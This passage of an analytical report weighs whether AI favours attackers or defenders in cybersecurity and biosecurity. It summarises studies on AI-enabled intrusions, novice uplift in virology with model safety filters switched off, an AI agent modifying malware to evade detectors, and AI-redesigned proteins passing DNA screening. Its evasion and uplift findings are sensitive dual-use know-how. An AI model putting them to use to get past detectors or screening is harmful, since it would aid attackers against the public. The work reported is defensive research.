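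American agencies described a similar pattern. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that on December 5 the FBI said AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting organizations in several critical sectors since at least October. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Neither agency gave a count. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants organizations to contain such attacks automatically. Automatic containment is sensible against a fast attacker, but Chismon considered this kind of automation not yet ready to rely on.

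Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is more than seven times the earlier daily rate. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show how many. It may also overstate the number of break-ins, because one attack on a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

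### More attacks without more new flaws

Lists of exploited vulnerabilities count flaws, not victims, so a list can stay the same length while break-ins rise. Suppose attackers use 100 of the 10,000 flaws published in a year, each against 50 organizations, for a total of 5,000 break-ins. The next year, AI agents let them use 100 flaws against 500 organizations each, while defenders' AI tools double the number of published flaws to 20,000. Break-ins rise tenfold to 50,000, but the number of exploited flaws stays at 100. The share of flaws exploited falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which on its own would look like an improvement.

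Attackers can still exploit many old flaws. Nearly a third of the flaws that VulnCheck first saw exploited in early 2026 had been public for over a year. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* summarizes a 2026 breach study, apparently Verizon's annual one. The study found that organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38 percent a year earlier. An AI agent can attack without finding new flaws by trying every flaw on that list against every machine it can reach.

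Many attackers don't need a software flaw because they can log in with a stolen password or an access key that an employee left in a public file. The NCSC warned that AI tools can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. When advanced models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most of them also got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

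The study that Simulint summarizes found that exploiting known vulnerabilities had become the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31 percent of breaches, up from about 20 percent the year before. Finding and fixing more flaws would not have stopped the first step of the other 69 percent.

AI can also speed up the work that follows a break-in. In Anthropic's study, attackers increasingly used AI to look for accounts they could take over inside a network. Suppose an intruder used to need five days to reach a company's customer database, and the security team usually noticed on day three. If an AI agent gets there in six hours, the intruder can steal the data before the team would usually notice, even with the same flaw and an equally alert team.

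The autumn reports are evidence that *a* in the earlier cost example fell, because attackers could try more targets for less money. The AI Cyber Challenge and Project Glasswing are evidence that *d* fell for some defenders. Together, the reports fit the forecast that attackers gain first. But much of the recent gain seems to come from using AI to run familiar attacks cheaply, and relatively little from using it to find new flaws, the skill defenders have worked hardest to exploit. That is compatible with Withers's view that the effect differs by tool.

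### Limits of the evidence

All of these counts depend on somebody noticing an attack. A zero-day that a skilled government attacker uses against three embassies may never appear on any list. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to observe attacks, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws on those machines. Only 12 of the 61 were on CISA's list. Part of the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 also reflects more thorough record-keeping, because several WordPress security companies decided around the same time to catalog far more flaws in add-ons.

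Delay matters most for the newest flaws. If attackers keep to the pattern of early 2026, they won't start using many of this year's published flaws until 2027 or later. Garrity acknowledges this and thinks it is too early to say whether exploitation will eventually rise with publication.

It is also hard to tell when AI was involved. CVE entries have no standard label for flaws that AI found, and cloud companies often fix such flaws in their own services without requesting an entry. Defenders tend to have fixed these unlisted flaws fastest, so leaving them out probably makes AI-found flaws look more dangerous than they are. On the attackers' side, investigators recognize AI by its speed, its noise or its style of writing code, and will miss attackers who hide these signs. The opposite error is also possible, because once agencies know what Artex looks like, they will find it in more incidents,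 including some they would previously have attributed to ordinary criminals. Some of the autumn rise may therefore be due to better detection, though this can't easily explain why Japanese organizations reported so many more breaches of every kind.

Most of the figures come from organizations with something to sell or a budget to defend. VulnCheck's product is more valuable if most new flaws can safely wait, and Garrity calls AI-assisted discovery "overhyped." Google and Anthropic sell both AI models and protection against their misuse. The NCSC issued its November warning alongside plans for £130 million of new AI defense projects. None of these sources is neutral, though their interests don't all favor the same conclusion and don't make the figures wrong.

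The largest gap in the evidence is on the defenders' side, because nobody records attacks that didn't happen. If Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw that an attacker would have used, these statistics don't show the benefit. Even in Google's May case, where investigators had the exploit and knew of the plan, they couldn't say for certain that they had stopped a mass attack. Cyber insurers could help fill this gap. They know which customers scan and patch their systems with AI and which have filed claims, so they could compare break-in rates among companies of similar size and industry. The comparison would need care, since companies that adopt such tools early probably have better security in other ways too.

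## Does biological analysis help attackers as much as defenders?

Researchers have much less evidence in biology than in cybersecurity, where investigators can count break-ins. Bengio and colleagues explain that testing whether AI helps people make a weapon could break national security laws or treaties, so researchers often study harmless tasks that require similar skills. Governments also keep much of the relevant data secret.

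### Predictions that work in both directions

Suppose a drug company has 10,000 candidate molecules and a model that scores each one from 0 (harmless) to 100 (highly toxic). The company keeps the molecules with low scores, but somebody looking for a poison could use the same scores to find the most toxic ones. The model's developers can't remove the harmful use without also losing the safety screening, because both depend on identifying toxic molecules.

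Urbina and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a drug-discovery model that proposed new molecules and normally favored those with low toxicity. They changed it to favor high toxicity. Within hours, it had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some known and some new, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026). The experiment only produced a list, so it didn't show how many of the molecules would be as toxic as the model predicted or how hard they would be to make.

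Attackers wouldn't even need to reverse forecasts of how viruses evolve. EVEscape, a model published in 2023, learns from past virus sequences to estimate which mutations would help a virus avoid people's antibodies, and both vaccine designers and attackers could use those estimates. Chan and colleagues note that researchers used related models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict immune escape and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

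Attackers and defenders can use the same skill, but they may not benefit equally. Viruses change naturally, so the forecast is valuable to defenders even if nobody ever plans an attack. On the other hand, a vaccine designer wants to cover as many of the likely changes as possible, while an attacker needs only one that works.

But that one change would not be enough. Chan and colleagues point out that a novel sequence isn't necessarily dangerous, and that a highly harmful agent would probably need several properties at once, such as reproducing efficiently and spreading between people. If a design must succeed on four properties and a model gets each one right 60 percent of the time, only about 13 percent of its designs succeed on all four. A vaccine also has to meet several requirements, but its designers can test many candidates openly and learn from one another's failures.

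### Virology questions

The best-known measure of AI's practical knowledge in this area is the Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and elsewhere released in 2025. Its questions describe problems from virology laboratories. A typical question lists several statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no others. With five statements, random guessing would succeed about 3 percent of the time, so a low score can still reflect real knowledge.

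Virologists who answered questions in their own specialties scored 22.1 percent, and the best model scored 43.8 percent. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of the experts. Models have improved since then. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives its model's score on a related test about human pathogens as 61 percent, compared with 31 percent for experts. The comparison isn't exact, because each expert answered only the questions in their own field.

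Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. Their 57 participants had little or no experience with complex biological experiments and worked only on computers, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1 percent with the internet alone and 27.7 percent when they also had AI models, above the experts' 22.2 percent. On a molecular biology test, AI-assisted novices scored 25.3 percent, below the experts' 32.5 percent.

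In the study, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent with AI, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The study's headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds.

Coverage of a British result shows the same confusion. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure, compared with a group that had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as making success almost five times more likely. If 20 percent of the internet group had written a feasible plan, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54 percent of the AI group did, which is still a large effect but only 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

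In one test, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices with and without AI the scientific paper the task was based on, and AI made no clear difference. The researchers suspect that AI had mainly been helping people find the right literature. Only ten people took the written tests, and everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. On many tests, the models did better alone than novices did using them, so some participants probably ignored good advice.

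### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this help carries over to physical work. Earlier laboratory trials were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants and one with ten. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. They had to teach themselves five tasks that resemble parts of virus research. The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

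The researchers set goals for each task but gave no instructions. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
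| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant (*p* = 0.025), but the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI may therefore have helped a little, but it probably didn't triple the chance of success.

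The trial was less informative than the researchers had hoped because so few participants completed the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent would complete them with AI and 12 percent without it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the chances of success on the three tasks multiply. If each task has a 40 percent success rate, 6.4 percent of people complete all three. Raising each rate to 50 percent would nearly double that to 12.5 percent, but in a group of 76 that is only about five more people.

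A modest improvement at every step can therefore add up to a large one overall, and this trial could easily have missed it. But a real project would have more steps than the trial, in which Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and equipment, simplified some of the work, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous process.

### Bad advice or lack of practice?

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. These results suggest that participants lacked tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words.

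A reanalysis by SecureBio and the RAND Corporation attributes part of the lack of uplift to the models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the AI group's chats and notebooks from the DNA task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied list, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the correct pieces. But many had also requested wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of these 29 succeeded, which is 41 percent of the 29 and 21 percent of the original 56.

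The models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same 41 percent rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because people who avoided bad advice were likely to be more capable in other ways. Even among the 29 who had a workable plan, 17 failed to carry it out.

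In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that security experts overestimate how much inexperience prevents misuse. They distinguish basic skills, which people can learn in weeks, from the judgment needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They think misuse could require mainly the basic skills, and note that 7,500 students, some still in high school, compete each year to engineer biological systems. The trial partly supports their view, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells in eight weeks. But competing students usually have teachers and teammates, and few people in the trial completed the whole sequence alone.

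AI may also be starting to supply the judgment that takes people years to develop. AISI found that the best models were up to 90 percent better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Deciding what to do next seems harder. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to the point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best agents met only about 41 percent of the criteria for a good choice, though one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* adds that tests built from images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory results.

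Robots could reduce the need for manual laboratory skill. In experiments for *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. Chan and colleagues describe a system with two robotic arms that grew cells about as well as people do. Legitimate laboratories will probably benefit first because they can buy such machines openly, but the machines could also help an intruder or a malicious employee.

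Researchers running laboratory trials will struggle to keep up with these changes. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The trial mostly tested models from mid-2025, which were out of date by the time the results appeared in February 2026.

### Software and biology, step by step

Defenders against disease follow much the same steps as defenders of software, but most of the steps take far longer.

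| Step | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness | A model reads the code, and a crash can confirm the flaw within minutes | A model makes a prediction, and a laboratory may need weeks to check it |
| Making a countermeasure | Often a few lines of code | A vaccine, antibody or drug that works inside the body |
| Testing it | Automatic tests that take minutes or hours, then human review | Clinical trials that usually take months or years |
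| Distributing it | A download that costs almost nothing to copy | Doses that people have to make, ship and give to patients |

Nobody can patch the human body the way a maintainer patches a program. A vaccine prepares the immune system for a particular threat but leaves the body's weakness in place, so developers may have to start again if the threat changes enough. Regulators also have good reason not to skip testing, because a hurried vaccine could injure healthy people, whereas a hurried patch may take a server down for an afternoon.

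Some people will refuse a vaccine or respond poorly to it, much as some machines never receive updates. But when enough people are immune, a contagious disease spreads more slowly, which makes unvaccinated people safer too. This gives biological defense an advantage, since updating one computer usually does little to protect an outdated one in another building.

Attackers also work more slowly in biology than in software. Someone with a software exploit can try it on a private copy of the target hundreds of times in an afternoon, then copy it for free. A biological attacker has to obtain materials and equipment, may have to get past DNA manufacturers that screen orders, and risks infection. They also have no safe way to test whether a design affects people as the model predicted. But a contagious agent replicates on its own after release, while defenders have to manufacture every dose of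 the vaccine.

### How much can AI shorten the wait?

AI has made the second step, designing a countermeasure, much faster. Many antibodies and drugs work by attaching to a particular protein, and AI models can now design proteins that do the same. Claude generated 318,000 designs in 64 hours, and 17 of the 211 tested in a laboratory (8 percent) met the preset standard for binding, according to *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. Chan and colleagues report that AlphaProteo, a Google DeepMind system, designed proteins that bound their targets 3 to 300 times as strongly as those from earlier methods. Another model produced more stable versions of a flu surface protein, the part of the virus that most flu vaccines teach the immune system to recognize.

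These are laboratory results, and a protein that binds well may still fail as a medicine. It may break down too quickly in the body, cause side effects or be too expensive to make.

Design also took up little of the time needed to develop COVID-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence within days. Regulators issued the first authorizations based on large trials that December. If design takes ten days out of 330, a model that finishes it in one day shortens the wait by less than 3 percent. AI could save more time by identifying candidates that are likely to fail in trials or by improving production, but good binding results aren't evidence that it can do either.

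Defenders can gain more by starting before an outbreak. A forecast of immune escape could help a company update a vaccine before the new variant spreads, much as developers can repair a flaw before releasing a program. Bengio and colleagues also suggest developing broad-spectrum antivirals, drugs that work against many viruses. Researchers could do much of the testing before an outbreak, when a delay would lead to fewer deaths. This requires spending money on products that may never be needed.

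### Do attackers gain more?

AI may help attackers as much as defenders because it supplies the expertise that inexperienced attackers lack most. A vaccine company already employs virologists, so expert answers to basic questions help it less than they help a novice. As more people gain the relevant skills, more might also misuse them. If 10,000 people could carry out an attack and one in a million of them attempted it each year, there would be one attempt per century on average. If AI raised the number of capable people to one million, there would be one per year. Vaccine programs would not improve a hundredfold from the same increase in skilled people, because their main delays come from trials and production.

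Organized groups and governments are a concern as well as novices. Chan and colleagues expect organized groups to benefit more than lone attackers, because their members can pool their skills and turn information into practical work. Governments may gain less in relative terms, but even a small improvement could matter when they already have specialists and advanced laboratories. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can let experts test and refine far more designs than before. This would help both expert attackers and expert defenders.

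The main argument against a large advantage for attackers is that they still have to do the physical work. Someone who knows the answer to a laboratory question still needs equipment, regulated materials and practice, and the 2025 trial found no increase in the number of novices who finished the core tasks. Researchers have used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. But Chan and colleagues found no published, laboratory-confirmed case of AI designing a new human pathogen. Defenders also have far more trained people, who can work openly and share their results.

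AI has clearly reduced the cost of digital work for both sides, but physical work still makes up most of each side's costs. Neither *a* nor *d* in the earlier cost example has therefore fallen as much as the test scores suggest. This is more reassuring about novices than about trained people, who already have the practical skills and whom the trial didn't study. The finding is also about 2025 models. Better advice and cheaper laboratory automation would lower the attacker's remaining costs, while the defender would still have to wait for clinical trials.

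### Protections with little offensive use

Some protections don't depend on analyzing the pathogen. An air filter traps particles whichever virus they carry, and a well-fitting respirator does the same for its wearer. Germicidal ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of microbes in the air so they can't reproduce. Like memory-safe programming languages, these measures can stop an attack that nobody has foreseen.

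They also come close to Jervis's fortress. A filter in a school's ventilation system protects the people inside and can't be used to infect anyone. Protective equipment has a small offensive use because it could shield someone handling dangerous material, but they can already buy it. Improving filters depends little on models that predict how viruses change, so a government can fund this work without also improving an attacker's tools. Bengio and colleagues include reducing indoor transmission among the measures that can probably lower biological risk whether or not AI is involved.

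Slowing transmission also makes faster vaccines more useful. If an outbreak begins with 100 infections and the total doubles every *T* days, there will have been 100 × 2^(*t*/*T*) infections after *t* days.

| Doubling time | Infections after 100 days | Infections after 330 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | about 2 million | more than the world's population |
| 28 days | about 1,200 | about 350,000 |

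Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or change their behavior, so the formula fails for large outbreaks. But it shows why the two kinds of defense work well together. With a doubling time of 7 days, a vaccine that takes 330 days comes too late to prevent most infections, and designing it nine days sooner makes little difference. With a doubling time of 28 days, most people are still uninfected when the vaccine arrives, and if it arrives nine days sooner, about a fifth fewer people have been infected by then.

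Physical protections have to be in place before they are needed, and they don't stop diseases that spread through food, water or insects. People take off masks to eat, filters need replacing, and conventional germicidal lamps have to be placed where they won't harm people's eyes and skin. The owner of a building also pays for cleaner air, while much of the benefit goes to visitors and to the people they would otherwise have infected. Murphy and Stone describe a similar problem with companies that leak customers' data.

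## Do detection tools teach attackers how to evade them?

Unlike an air filter, a detector may become less effective against an attacker who knows about it, because an attacker who learns what it misses can design around it. Anyone who can submit examples to a detector and see its results can learn what it misses, even without knowing how it works.

### Learning from a detector's answers

A spam filter's rules may be secret, but a spammer can open an account with the same email service, send messages to it and see which ones arrive. Each result reveals something about which messages the filter blocks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates research on deceiving spam filters to 2004 in its guide to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data.

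Some detectors report a confidence score, such as "83 percent likely to be malicious", which an attacker can use to check whether a change helped. Others give only a verdict, which slows attackers down but doesn't stop them. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute detector on similar data and look for examples that fool it. These often fool the real detector too, because models trained for the same task tend to separate malicious from harmless inputs in similar ways.

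Attackers can query some detectors much more easily than others. Anyone can install a commercial virus scanner on their own computer and test it in private as often as they like. To test a hospital's network monitor, an attacker usually has to do something suspicious on the hospital's network, which may give the attack away.

### Malware scanners

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacker can achieve with few queries. The researchers used a substitute detector to train an AI agent to alter malicious Android apps without changing what the apps do. The agent could then query the real target at most 20 times per app, and each answer was only "malicious" or "benign". The researchers tested seven detector designs from the research literature, using apps that all seven had originally caught. After the agent's changes, 78.8 percent of the apps evaded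 detection, with an average of 7.4 queries each.

Much of this success came from the detectors' weakness rather than the agent's skill. When the researchers chose among the same alterations at random, 59.4 percent of the apps still evaded detection.

The agent was also useful for defense. McFadden and colleagues retrained a detector on the altered apps over 15 rounds, which cut attackers' success rate to below 17 percent, even though these attackers could see the detector's confidence scores. The protection weakened when attackers could make kinds of alterations the defender had not trained against. An evasion tool is therefore dual-use, like a bug finder, and a defender who runs it first can close some of the gaps it finds.

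Google researchers Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues found a similar weakness in Gmail's attachment scanning, which they describe in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). Running every specialized scanner on every file would be too slow, so Gmail uses a small model called Magika to help identify the file type and choose the scanner. Google had published Magika as open-source software and used the same version in Gmail, so an attacker could study it in private. The researchers misled Magika in 90 percent of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file, and showed that a malicious file could then pass through the whole system. They had the Gmail team's permission and sent no malware to other users.

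Nasr and colleagues then looked for a way to keep Magika public without helping attackers. Retraining a private version helped only a little, because attackers could train several substitutes of their own. Training it on altered files lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones from 99 percent to below 90 percent at the strongest setting. The best solution was a private version that scrambles each file's data with a secret key before the model processes it. Against this version, even a well-funded attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20 percent of the time. Google now uses it in Gmail. The researchers claim only that studying the public copy no longer gives attackers an advantage, not that the private version stops every attack.

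The laboratory results show what a determined attacker could do, but real attackers now seldom go to this much trouble. NIST describes a study of a commercial tool that detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages the tool was unsure about, researchers found 100 that someone had deliberately disguised, all with fairly simple image edits. Nasr and colleagues know of very few criminals who have used the mathematical methods from the research literature, probably because easier ones usually work.

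### Blending in and picking targets

Laboratory attacks on network monitors are even less realistic. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, notes that many studies assume attackers know more than they would in practice, or alter the numbers that describe network traffic without checking that anyone could send such traffic. For example, a researcher can edit a table to show a connection moving 40 gigabytes in zero seconds, which no attacker could do.

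To blend in on a network, an intruder needs to know what is normal there, which is also what an anomaly detector estimates. Suppose the accounting computer described earlier normally sends 5 megabytes a day. An intruder who knows this could steal data at the same rate, but 40 gigabytes would take 8,000 days, or about 22 years. The detector would limit the theft without raising an alarm. The intruder could look for a busier computer, but the search takes time and creates more chances of being noticed.

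Attackers also look for anomalies when they choose targets, since the weakest machine on a network is often the one that differs from the rest, perhaps because someone forgot to update it. Yang, Chen and colleagues describe a November 2021 break-in at a supercomputing center in Illinois in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. The intruder failed on several machines before finding a database server with a faulty configuration, and was downloading files onto it two minutes later. The intruder needed persistence more than AI, but AI agents can run the same kind of search across many more machines. The center's staff could have run a similar search to find and fix the server, with the advantage of inspecting every machine from the inside.

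### One real alarm in a hundred

Suppose a company's network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 99 percent of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. On an average day it flags 9.9 malicious events and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 1 percent of its alarms are real.

The detector is accurate, but harmless events outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. This is called the base-rate problem. If *b* is the share of events that are malicious, *t* the share of those that the detector catches and *w* the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is:

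*b* × *t* / (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *w*)

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 9.9 | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) uses numbers similar to the example's to argue that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do. In the example, catching every malicious event instead of 99 percent of them would add only one real alarm every ten days. Axelsson thought a useful detector might have to flag no more than one harmless event in 100,000 and doubted that anyone could achieve this. The example's false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent is lower than the 0.5 to 2 percent that *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be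 Made Robust?* (2026) treats as typical for malware detectors, although these classify files, which are usually much less numerous than network events.

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, 1,010 alarms take 168 hours, or a day's work for 21 people. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper sponsored by a security vendor, uses the same calculation to estimate that a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts. It also cites a survey in which nearly half of all alerts were not investigated.

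Yang and colleagues found an even lower share of real alarms in practice. The Illinois center's network monitor raised 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day. A security team of nine people handled them with the help of some automatic blocking. Only about 0.01 percent of the alerts were connected to successful attacks. At least 27 percent came from failed attacks, and 49 percent were correct matches with an innocent explanation, such as an old program that the center had knowingly kept. The network alerts still could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in that period. These proportions may differ at an ordinary company, because the center's network is unusually open to allow outside researchers to use it.

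Only the defender bears this burden. Most of an attacker's guesses about which machines are weak are also wrong, but a program can test each one in seconds and, as Chismon noted, failures do the attacker little harm. The defender has to pay someone to investigate each alarm, and may lose the company's data by dismissing a real one.

Attackers also benefit from the defender's false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that overloaded analysts silence whole categories of alerts or look only at those marked severe, which leaves gaps that skilled attackers can exploit. Trying to catch disguised attacks can make the overload worse. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that detection rules based on general characteristics, which are thought to catch more attacks, significantly increase analysts'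 workload.

AI could take over some of the checking. If a model dismissed 95 percent of the false alarms in the example and kept 95 percent of the real ones, analysts would have about 60 alarms a day to check, of which 9 would be real. That would greatly reduce their work, but attackers could try to fool the model too. Ndichu and colleagues find that few studies have tested such systems in real security centers or against attackers who adapt.

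### The 2025 test of DNA screening

DNA manufacturers also use detectors, which compare the sequence in each order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins before the order is filled. When NIST sent a blind test of ordinary sequences to the developers of several screening tools, every tool caught more than 95 percent of the dangerous ones, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*. But *Beyond sequence similarity* points out that this method can rule out only known sequences and their close variants. Two proteins with quite different sequences may do the same thing in a cell.

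Wittmann and colleagues tested this weakness in a study that *Science* published in October 2025. They used open-source AI to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. The variants had new sequences but were meant to keep the original proteins' structure. Some passed the screening. The researchers then helped the developers update the tools, which caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, according to GlobalSpec.

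The 3 percent does not measure an attacker's chance of success, because nobody knows how many of the computer-predicted designs would work, and an attacker would have to complete other steps besides getting the DNA. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a follow-up by the same group, tested four updated tools on shorter pieces of redesigned sequences. Two detected them reliably without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. The researchers still saw an urgent need for other approaches, such as screening for what a protein does.

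Publishing the study in full could have helped people evade screening, so the team treated the weakness like a zero-day. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with outside partners. The team delayed publication until the screening updates were in wide use. It also consulted government agencies and biosecurity organizations. Some wanted everything made public so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted less released to limit the risk of misuse.

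As a compromise, the nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) holds the data and code in tiers by how hazardous they are. Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of experts reviews each request, and approved users sign agreements that include a promise of secrecy. The team gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. The arrangement includes rules for releasing material once the risk subsides and for handing it to another organization if IBBIS closes.

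Defenders had an unusual advantage here because updating a few screening tools improved protection at many manufacturers, whereas a hospital network has no such central point to update. Attackers also take a greater risk when they test a manufacturer's screening than when they test a spam filter, because a customer who places suspicious orders has to give a name, an address and a means of payment.

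### Watching for growth

Disease surveillance can also work with or without a list of pathogens to look for. Targeted tests such as PCR, which copies chosen stretches of genetic material until there is enough to detect, find only the pathogens they were designed to detect. Untargeted sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can pick up a virus that is not in any database.

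The main drawback of untargeted sequencing is low sensitivity. *Sequencing the wastewater virome* cites a 2023 study in which researchers could attribute less than 0.6 percent of the fragments in wastewater to viruses, even after removing solids and bacteria. Most of the viruses it detects in sewage infect bacteria or plants. *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* found untargeted sequencing of wastewater too insensitive to track how human viruses spread. Enriching the samples for known respiratory viruses helped, but that again requires a list of viruses to look for.

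Clinical samples give a similar result. *Unveiling pathogens and contaminants* tested blood plasma from a patient with hepatitis E. Untargeted sequencing detected the virus reliably from about 1,000 international units per milliliter, but recovered nearly all of its genome only above about 50,000. The study concluded that the method can't yet replace PCR for detecting pathogens. *Advances in Wastewater-Based Epidemiology for Pandemic Surveillance* reports that higher costs have limited the use of untargeted sequencing in wastewater.

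A program that sequences everything can look for any sequence that keeps becoming more common. Suppose it reads 100 million fragments from a city's wastewater each week, and a new virus accounts for one of them in the first week and doubles every week. If analysts need 100 fragments to be confident that the growth is real, they have enough in week 8. Reading ten times as many fragments would give them enough in week 5. Sequencing would cost up to ten times as much, but gaining three weeks may be worth it for a fast-spreading disease.

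Knowing exactly how this system works would help an attacker little, unlike having a good forecast of viral escape. A redesigned sequence may get past a list of known threats, but the virus must still become more common to cause an epidemic, and the system detects that growth. However, it raises an alarm only after people are infected, whereas DNA screening can stop an attack before it starts. It also produces false leads, because many harmless microbes become more common with the seasons. If it follows 1,000,000 sequences and 0.1 percent of them become more common for harmless reasons, analysts have 1,000 false leads. They can remove many of these by requiring growth over several weeks or in several cities, but waiting leaves less time to respond.

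### What favors the detector's owner

A detector's owner knows things that outsiders don't. *BARS* (2026), a study of false alarms in network monitoring, assumes that attackers can't see the monitor's training data or which traffic features it uses. This is realistic for most outsiders, though the study leaves out attackers who imitate normal traffic. Local knowledge also helps people judge alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites earlier research in which knowing a particular network improved people's decisions more than general security expertise did. For example, someone who knows that the accounting department sends its records to an auditor abroad every March can quickly dismiss an alarm about the transfer.

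The owner can also make it harder for attackers to learn what the detector catches. An email service can limit how many messages a new account may send and close accounts that seem to be testing the filter. Keeping alarm thresholds secret also helps, because an attacker who doesn't know the limit has to stay well below its likely value. The owner can replace a leaked threshold or key if someone notices the leak.

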